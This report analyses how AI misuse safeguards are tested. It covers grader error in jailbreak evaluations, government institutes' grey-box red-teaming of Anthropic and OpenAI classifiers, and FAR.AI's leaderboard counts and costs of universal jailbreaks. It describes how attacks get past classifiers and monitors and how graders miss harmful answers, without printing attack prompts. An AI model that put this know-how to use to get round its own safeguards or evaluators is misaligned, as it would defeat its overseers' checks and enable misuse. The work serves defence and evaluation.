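The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the others. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. Tom's Hardware illustrates this with attacks that flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy these, so a jailbreak that produces an ordinary one adds nothing. A jailbreak would score higher if it produced a better attack than those for sale.

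The capability baseline rises as other models and tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score 2 in 2026 and 0 in 2028. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it means that a rating needs a date and that a developer's ratings could fall over the years without any improvement in its safeguards. A jailbreak could even score 0 for capability gain when the classifier fails completely on a request, because a less protected model would have given the same help.

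For this reason the framework can't supply a PFD. The likelihood scores describe how hard a jailbreak is to find and then to use, not how often attackers will succeed. Capability scope also differs from universality, because it counts categories of attack. The top score, as Tom's Hardware describes it, sets no minimum share of requests that must succeed within each category. A jailbreak found only after something like OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing would presumably score 0 for ease of discovery, at least until somebody published it.

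Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) says the draft is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks. Tom's Hardware found Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework strikingly similar, including the moving baseline, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its framework before then.

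### How graders change the result

Every success rate so far depends on a grader. Expert graders are expensive, so testers with thousands of answers to grade mostly use software. Three studies from 2026 measured how much the choice of grader affects the results.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight types of attack on three open models, with 50 harmful requests per model, and compared three grading procedures. The crudest counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. In the third, a larger language model checked whether the answer was a refusal, then rated how specific and convincing it was. For one type of attack, the procedures counted 144 (96.0%), 94 (62.7%) and 4 (2.7%) successes out of the same 150 cases. This attack ranked first of the eight under two procedures and last under the third.

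The researchers then read 50 of one model's answers to this attack. In 31 of them, the model had only restated the request, which gave no harmful help, but keyword matching wrongly counted these answers as successful attacks because they contained no refusal phrase. For another attack type, the disagreement went the other way, with the trained classifier counting no successes and the language model counting 56 of 150. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to settle which was right, and they don't claim statistical significance.

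*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) had eight language models grade the same answers. Each of the two main sets contained an open model's answers to 900 attack prompts, which the graders sorted into refusals, evasions, compliance (actual harmful help) and gibberish. In the first set, the share of answers graded as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. In the second, one grader found no compliance, while another found 179 cases, or 19.9%.

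The three lowest compliance rates in each set came from small graders, models with 8 or 9 billion parameters that many researchers use because they run cheaply on one chip. These graders mostly classed harmful answers as evasions. The instructions associated evasion with certain styles of writing, and some attacks produce harmful content in those styles. Without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate was only about two to three times the lowest.

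The usual check on a grader, which measures its agreement with a reference grader, would not have caught this. The grader that found no compliance in the second set still agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader on 78% of the answers, because most were obvious refusals that both graders recognised. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers a grader put in each class. These counts are easy to publish, and a result of 180 evasions and zero harmful answers should make readers suspicious.

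The better graders may also have undercounted compliance. Four people labelled samples from the two sets, and their labels gave weighted compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with the reference grader's 16.5% and 14.9% on the same items. However, the samples were small, and the people used slightly different categories.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used human judgments as the reference throughout. Mu compared six published graders on two sets of 400 and 330 labelled answers, and gave the five that need a language model the same one. The second set contains no refusals, and its human labels count 73 of the 330 answers as successful attacks, or 22.1%. The error counts for three of the graders on this set follow from Mu's published percentages:

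| Grader | Successes missed (of 73) | Failures wrongly flagged (of 257) | Measured success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JADES | 6 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 8 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 18 | 30 | 25.8% |

JADES, which splits each harmful question into weighted parts, did best on both sets. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, misjudged 48 answers, three times as many as JADES. Its overall rate is still only 3.7 points too high because most of its errors cancel out. A grader can therefore give a reasonable average while being wrong about which attacks worked, and a developer needs to know which ones worked to fix particular weaknesses.

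The team that built JADES also built the 400-answer set, and the team that built JailMeter, another grader, also built the 330-answer set. Mu therefore puts more weight on results that hold on both sets. All three studies graded answers from open or older models without production classifiers, so they provide evidence about graders but not about how well current safeguards work.

Grading errors can make a safeguard look better or worse, depending on the grader. Bin Safi's small models, used as graders, made the attacked models look much safer than they probably were, while keyword matching had the opposite effect.

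### Correcting a measured rate

If testers know a grader's error rates, they can correct for them. Let m be the share of true successes the grader misses, and f the share of failures it counts as successes.

measured rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

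A grader with the error rates from FAR.AI's study misses 23.6% of true successes and wrongly flags 2.3% of failures as successes. Suppose it measures a success rate of 75%.

true rate = (0.75 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.023) = 0.727 / 0.741 ≈ 0.98

With this grader, an attack must actually work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold of 75% measured successes. An attack that works on 90% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 69% and not count as universal.

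The correction is different at other measured rates:

| Measured success rate | Implied true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 75% | 98% |

When the success rate is below about 9%, the grader overstates it, because it wrongly flags more failures than it misses successes. Strong classifiers tend to produce rates this low. A measured rate of 1% would imply a true rate below zero, which is impossible, so either the assumed error rates are wrong or the sample was unrepresentative by chance. At such low rates, testers should read every flagged answer, which is feasible because there are few. Missed successes are harder to find. If 2% of the answers that the grader passed as harmless are harmful, a random sample of 100 of those answers has about a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones.

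The formula works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the answers under test as on the answers used to measure them. Small differences in those rates matter when the measured rate is high. If the grader missed 20% instead of 23.6%, a measured rate of 75% would imply a true rate of about 94%. If it missed 26%, the formula would give an impossible 101%.

Bin Safi's results suggest that error rates often don't carry over from one type of attack to another. One of the small graders agreed with the reference grader on 8 of 10 harmful answers from one type of attack in the first set, but on only 53 of 152 across all types. If the reference grader is right, the small grader missed 20% of the harmful answers from that one type and 65% across all types. Testers who want to correct a result should therefore have people label a sample of answers from the same attacks and the same safeguard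 configuration, rather than use error rates from an earlier study.

Even a small rate of wrong flags becomes a serious problem when testers make repeated attempts. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each request and counts the safeguard as having failed if the grader flags any of them. If the grader wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one answer for about 90% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The correction above doesn't solve this problem because it applies to single answers. The tester would have to measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the step that picks the worst of the 100 answers.

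## Testing by government institutes

Two government bodies can switch off an AI company's misuse classifiers, see how close a request came to the threshold and read the policy that the classifiers enforce, if the company volunteers this access. Customers can attack the product but can't do any of these things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested advanced AI models since November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced then that it would give both companies feedback on their models in close collaboration with the British institute.

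### How the institutes test

The most detailed descriptions of the procedure are in two company posts dated 12 September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*.

Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of a model, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them running. Testers first developed attacks against the base model, then refined them against versions with progressively more safeguards. An attack on the finished product can fail because the model refused or because a classifier blocked the answer, and a tester who sees only the product may not know which. Adding the safeguards in stages makes the cause much clearer.

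Some of the versions were "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. Testers also use these models as a baseline for grading jailbroken answers, because a jailbreak can make an answer worse than what the same model would have written without any safeguards.

The system card for GPT-5.6 reports OpenAI's own tests of a jailbreak with and without safeguards. Without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks in CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity exercises. With the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, and with blocking switched off, it solved 83.0%, so the jailbreak barely harmed the model's performance. With an early version of the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, so an attacker would have kept about 12% of the model's ability on these tasks.

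The institutes also use less protected models to measure capabilities. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both institutes a version that refused fewer cyber requests, and CAISI used it whenever the launch version refused. A high score in this kind of test means the model is capable, but it isn't evidence that anyone got past the safeguards.

OpenAI also let AISI switch off individual safeguards. This access lets a tester measure directly how often the classifiers miss attacks that have already got past the trained refusals, which is the rate required for layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Neither company's post gives any such rates.

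The institutes have grey-box access, meaning they can see part of a system's inner workings. Anthropic supplied details of its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, its internal safeguards reports, and its content policy, including the specific requests it prohibits. It also showed testers the classifier scores in real time, so they could see how close a blocked request came to getting through. A customer learns only that the request was blocked. OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse and its safety monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning the monitor writes out before deciding whether to block an answer.

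Testing proceeds in rounds. AISI attacks a prototype and reports what it finds, the developer changes the safeguards, and AISI attacks again. OpenAI's work with AISI on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further classifier training. Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases.

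AISI also tested OpenAI's products end to end and found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Such faults can make a working classifier ineffective, and a tester who examined only the classifier would not find them.

Government institutes may test a safeguard over several rounds and help the developer redesign it between them. This is a good way to improve the safeguard, but it makes the results harder to use as evidence. Each round tests a version that the developer then changes, so only the last round can describe the product that customers use, and only if the developer changes nothing afterwards.

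### AISI's principles for developers

AISI has also published advice on how developers should evaluate their own safeguards. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, summarises a longer paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. The process has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers they should stop and any assumptions. Developers can derive these requirements from their usage policies or safety commitments.
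2. Describe the planned safeguards. System safeguards prevent someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep such people off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as attacks by human testers, automated attacks and results on existing sets of requests. Third parties should gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
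4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outsiders for criticism and publishing a redacted version.

A developer who followed these steps would have a stated function, test evidence, outside review and a schedule for retesting. An auditor would also need an acceptable failure rate, which the steps don't set. In AISI's example, the rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. No classifier can meet that requirement literally. Naming the attackers narrows the claim, but without an acceptable failure rate, a tester who broke the safeguard once in 500 attempts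 still couldn't say whether it had passed.

AISI's summary of the steps doesn't mention false refusals either. A classifier that blocked every attack and half of all legitimate biology requests would satisfy it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that there is no agreed way to judge or compare safeguards. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including false-positive rates on harmless prompts.

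*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025), which UK AISI staff worked on, describes a hypothetical developer whose testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into a model of how much such obstacles deter misuse. The model produces an estimate of risk, which the developer can update during deployment. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this method as a way to connect safeguard tests with decisions. The method requires a figure for attackers' effort, and AISI later published a few such figures.

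### Who published which results

AISI wrote some of the public accounts of its tests, and developers wrote others.

| Safeguards tested | Findings published by | Time to a universal jailbreak | Results of retesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Anthropic | Not stated | Testers found further weaknesses after deployment |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards, May to August 2025 | OpenAI | Not stated | Universal jailbreaks took sophisticated techniques by the end |
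| Unnamed system A, biology | AISI | 10 minutes | Not stated |
| Unnamed system B, biology, released six months after A | AISI | Over 7 hours | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, cyber, 2026 | AISI and OpenAI | 6 hours | AISI could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6, cyber, 2026 | OpenAI | Often within hours | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round |

When the two companies described their work with the institutes in September 2025, the institutes added very little. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given the institute non-public tools and safeguard details, but left the findings to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also left the findings to those posts, so the companies chose which ones to describe. The institutes would probably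 have objected to a false statement in a post they linked to, but they had less reason to object to an omission.

According to Anthropic, CAISI and AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. The institutes found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one jailbreak, because patching only that one would have left similar ones working. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of attempts, the time they took or the share of questions answered, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from it.

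The invited attackers in Sharma and colleagues' trial found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, while the institutes found several in classifiers of the same family. The results are compatible, because the prototype was unusually strict and the institutes tested other versions with much better access. But the invited attackers' failure wasn't evidence that later versions had no universal jailbreaks.

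OpenAI's post describes its safeguards more favourably. According to OpenAI, AISI believed that the biology safeguards had become substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak that got past all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags there were, or how many hours the last successful attack took compared with the first.

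CAISI's most specific finding in these posts isn't about misuse classifiers. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take over the session. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Classifier weaknesses rarely have such a clean fix, since retraining a classifier to catch one jailbreak may not help against the next. (CAISI also retested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the dispute over that model in mid-2026.)

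### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI gives the clearest account of its own results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (UK government, 2025), released on 18 December 2025. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted prohibited information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The report covers work on more than 30 systems but doesn't specify how many had their safeguards tested.

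AISI compared how much effort experts needed to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. For the older system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit a vulnerability that was already public. For the newer one, experts had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

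The increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain because there was only one search per system. If each search had a constant chance of success per minute, one observation per system, with a ratio of about 42, would give a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 800 for the true ratio. That assumption is generous, because part of the 10 minutes was spent looking up somebody else's discovery. AISI also chose these two tests to illustrate progress in the best-defended domain and didn't name the systems, so an outsider can't connect either time to a particular safeguard configuration.

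Progress elsewhere was much slower. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same system could be hard to jailbreak on biology and much easier on other subjects, sometimes answering malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI suggests that biological misuse is easier to block because fewer harmless uses look similar to it. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate classifier.

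More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort a company puts into its defences. An analyst using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) therefore shouldn't transfer a credit from one company's classifier to another's, or from biology to cyberattacks, without separate evidence.

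AISI also warns that it measured success against the two biology systems by compliance, meaning whether the model answered requests it should have refused, and not by whether a novice could use the answers. An expert's success in seven hours can therefore overstate the danger from a safeguard's failure, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to cause one.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced that it had developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Three months later it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

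### GPT-5.5

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in the first half of 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in sessions where the model acts over many turns. The six-hour figure comes from OpenAI's system card, but AISI also published its own account of the test, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same main finding from that account.

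OpenAI chose the queries, which would be a serious weakness if AISI had failed to break the safeguards. A developer might pick requests that its classifier handles well, and a good result would then be weak evidence about other requests. The choice matters less here because the result was bad for OpenAI, but it still limits what the test can measure. Neither the number of queries nor the range of cyberattacks they covered is public, and "all queries" is much stronger evidence if there were 200 than if there were eight.

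After AISI broke an earlier version of the safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. It gave AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem in that version prevented AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked. The launch went ahead without that verification.

The fixes may have worked. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testing campaigns. But blocking known attacks is easier than blocking new ones, and the AISI test had shown that an expert could find a new one within a working day. An analyst would have to treat the final version as unverified or find other evidence that its fixes work.

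### GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attacks and fixes. AISI could see the safety monitor's chain of thought, the exact wording of the policy and how the classifiers labelled each request. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some of them let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also did not appear to lower its scores on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

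OpenAI designed the safeguards to make finding a universal jailbreak take considerable time and effort, and it accepts that some will probably exist for any model. It worries less about a jailbreak that works for only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak at each step would soon get stuck. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle. AISI's testers often found one in hours, though they had help that no customer would get.

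By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If the safeguards had only a few weaknesses and OpenAI was fixing them, each round of testing should have taken longer than the last, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025. OpenAI hasn't published how long each round took, so readers can't tell whether the cyber safeguards were improving slowly or not at all.

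OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that the cyber safeguards were weaker. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap matches AISI's finding that biology is usually better defended.

OpenAI's automated search gave a more reassuring result. The best universal jailbreak from that search solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks before OpenAI's fixes and none afterward. That drop is compatible with AISI finding other attacks. It mainly shows how much a safeguard's measured performance depends on who looks for the attacks, since OpenAI's search alone would have made the safeguards look much better.

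### Does privileged access exaggerate the danger?

OpenAI objects that results like these overstate what ordinary attackers could do. In its 2025 work with AISI, it switched off the system that bans accounts and gave the testers tools and information that real attackers wouldn't have. Someone who tried to develop the same jailbreak through the public product would set off many flags and probably lose their account before succeeding.

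The objection is a good one as far as search times are concerned. Six hours with grey-box access is not an estimate of how long a criminal would need. But it has less force against the finding that a universal jailbreak exists, since a jailbreak that took privileged access to find may need none to use. The two findings play different parts in a LOPA calculation. Let q be the chance that an attacker finds or obtains a universal jailbreak, and r the probability of failure on demand (PFD) against an attacker who has none. If the jailbreak nearly always works, then

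PFD ≈ q + (1 − q) × r

Suppose 30% of attackers have a universal jailbreak (q = 0.3) and the classifier fails against 1% of the rest (r = 0.01). The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then about 0.31, and reducing r to zero would lower it only to 0.30. Once testers have shown that universal jailbreaks exist, the credit a classifier deserves depends mostly on how few attackers can get one, and the testers' privileged access makes that number harder to judge.

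Attackers can make up for poor access with time. If, for illustration, grey-box access and the absence of bans made AISI's experts 100 times faster, their six hours on GPT-5.5 would equal 600 hours for equally skilled attackers without those advantages. A team of five could do that in about three weeks of full-time work, which would deter most criminals but would be unlikely to deter a government. An institute could measure the actual speedup by having two similarly skilled teams attack the same safeguard configuration, one with grey-box access and the other with an ordinary customer account.

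Knowledge also builds up from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 uses an updated version of the topic classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier releases, so somebody who had studied the old ones would already know something about the new ones. Anthropic found that sustained work with its systems let the institutes develop deep expertise and uncover more complex vulnerabilities. Patient attackers would presumably learn too, though more slowly. They could also use jailbreaks that other people had found. The 10-minute result in the Trends Report came from a vulnerability that was already public, so reproducing it didn't require the original discoverer's skill or access.

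Developers can fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which works better against jailbreaks that spread widely than against those that a small group keeps secret.

The weight of the objection therefore depends on the attacker. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes moderately skilled people with few resources who attack poorly defended targets indiscriminately. They would probably need far longer than AISI's search times suggest. The threat model also includes mid-tier nation states and organised cybercriminals, who could attempt an attack on industrial control systems or international banking. These groups can spend months on the work and use many accounts, so AISI's experts are a much better guide to what they could do. An analyst would need a separate PFD for each group.

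Account bans also need their own evidence, because a test with the bans switched off can't show whether they work. OpenAI may well be right that bans would stop most people who tried to develop a jailbreak, but the post on the 2025 work describes no trial in which AISI's experts had to find one while the bans were active. Until someone runs such a trial and reports how many accounts they lost, the bans' failure rate remains unmeasured.

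## Testing by independent organisations

Some private organisations test safeguards with the developer, who hires them or gives them access before a release. Others attack the public product without the developer's help. Testers who work with the developer can get unreleased models, have safeguards switched off, and report faults while there is still time to fix them. Outside testers have none of these advantages and may lack legal protection, but they can examine the product that customers use, run the same test on several companies' models, and publish without agreeing terms with anyone.

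The same organisation can work with a developer and also publish comparisons of that developer's models with competitors'. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes its work with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranked a newer OpenAI model alongside three competitors' models.

Organisations that are given access to a model don't always test its classifiers. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled its biology filters so that SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, could measure the model's capabilities. A helpful-only variant set a new record on a task that involves evading DNA-order screening, while the launch candidate refused the same task. These results show how much depends on the safeguards, but not how often the classifiers fail. SecureBio tested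 the safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations.

SecureBio publishes the terms on which it tests developers' models. It asks for models with and without safeguards, chooses its own methods and controls its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but it can't have unfavourable results removed. Some companies cover the cost of the tests, and SecureBio discloses this.

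### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers tested the models through the companies' paid APIs in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

The team used a language model to draft 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the motive, and in the other half the requester openly states a harmful aim. Two outside specialists rated each technical request. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with legitimate ones. The team also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini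 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from publications, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced attacker assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 requests per model. FAR.AI instead tested in three stages, and an attack had to pass each stage separately for each model and domain.

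| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak. The early stages should have screened out few of these, since an attack with a measured success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. An attack with a measured rate of 65% would still have about a 5% chance of reaching 54 successes in the full set.

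| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tuned the attacks to any particular model. The expert reused a small set of effective techniques, so the successful attacks don't represent hundreds of separate weaknesses.

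FAR.AI also tested three earlier models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in most other domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, which agrees with AISI's finding that developers usually defend biology best.

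### How FAR.AI derived the $14,200 bound

A search that finds no jailbreaks can still put an upper limit on how common jailbreaks are likely to be, though it can't give an average cost per jailbreak. Let x be the share of universal jailbreaks among all the attacks that FAR.AI's random search could have drawn. The chance that 1,000 random attacks include none is (1 − x)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when x is about 0.3%, so FAR.AI can be 95% confident that the share is no higher. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 334 attempts on average to find one.

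Each attack also needs enough tests to show that it is reliable. FAR.AI calculated that an attacker would need 103 requests to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence.

minimum average cost = price per request × 103 × 334

A bound of $14,200 corresponds to about 34,400 requests at 41 cents each. FAR.AI gives the same bound for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, although the models differ in price.

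The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of attempts produced a universal jailbreak, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 attempts. The bound also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and uses only the techniques in its pool.

A sensible attacker would first try each attack on eight requests and drop those that fail. Timm and colleagues estimate that this reduces the cost for Grok 4.5 in chemistry from $719 to $102, yet their bound for the two strongest models is $14,200 with or without this step. Nearly all attacks on those models would probably fail the quick test. If so, an attacker would need little more than eight requests per attack instead of 103, and by the same arithmetic the bound would fall to roughly $1,100. The $14,200 bound therefore best fits an attacker who tests every attack in full.

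FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 more simply, by dividing what it had spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The two methods give quite different results for the same safeguards. For Grok 4.5 in cyber, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives $24, while the estimate for an attacker who uses the quick test is $206. Across the five domains, the median of the quick-test estimates is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,200 bound is about 87 times the Grok median and 36 times the Gemini median, although the launch statement says "over a hundredfold". A bound of $1,100 would be only about seven and three times as high.

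The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the dollar figures. It stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their cost model. The raw counts, 385 and 231 against none, also support the ranking and don't depend on the cost model.

### Limits of the leaderboard

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave explains that the team deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the attack after a refusal and tries again. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but would have cost too much to run on this scale.

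The results for GPT-5.6 show how much this exclusion matters. FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak on the released Sol model. AISI's experts had grey-box access and could adapt their attacks, and they found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI worked to fix those jailbreaks, but the leaderboard alone makes the safeguards look much stronger than both results do together.

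The leaderboard covers only chat. FAR.AI sent each attack as a message, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, and graded whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. It didn't give the models tools or have them carry out tasks over many steps, as a serious cyberattacker probably would.

The models ran at different reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a request before it answers. In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium and the other two at high. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting favoured attackers of the two strongest models and can't explain why those models did better.

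Software graded the answers. To check it, five members of FAR.AI's attack team, none of them a specialist in the subject matter, labelled 600 answers by hand. They then reviewed the 84 answers on which they and the software had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. After this review, the software agreed with their labels on 89% of the 600 answers, and its measured miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. They didn't review the other answers, where they and the software may have made the same mistakes.

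Correcting for grader error matters most in biology, where the grading software missed a third of the successes that people had labelled. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average and would usually miss the 75% threshold. The lack of universal jailbreaks in biology may therefore be partly due to grading errors. These errors can't be the full explanation, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold.

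The check also provides little information about the strongest safeguards. It included 200 answers from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none were successful attacks according to the final labels. The sample therefore cannot show how often the software would miss a successful attack on an Anthropic or OpenAI model.

### Why the standard is a minimum

FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with the leaderboard. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of the attacks in FAR.AI's collection can reliably obtain harmful help in the five domains. Unlike AISI's principles for developers, it includes a measurable test, which a developer fails if an attack from the collection works on three quarters of the requests in a domain.

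Timm and colleagues call the standard minimal because most of the attack techniques come from public sources, and several developers already use the defences in their products and have described them publicly. A developer whose model fails has left out protection that its competitors have. The launch statement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, to techniques outside the collection, or in domains that FAR.AI didn't test.

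For layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a failed test is therefore much more informative than a passed one. The 385 universal jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 are a good reason to give its safeguards almost no credit in the affected domains against anyone who can combine public techniques. Finding none for Claude Fable 5 doesn't establish a particular probability of failure on demand (PFD), because real attackers won't restrict themselves to FAR.AI's collection.

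A developer could also train its safeguards on these techniques and pass without making them much more resistant to other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the collection over time, which should make this less useful. It offers the unredacted report to governments, developers and established security researchers, so other verifiers can examine the attacks without the public seeing them.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

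SecureBio's safeguard test measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones when a user asks directly, without a jailbreak. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them by hand, and the prompts needed approval in three rounds of review.

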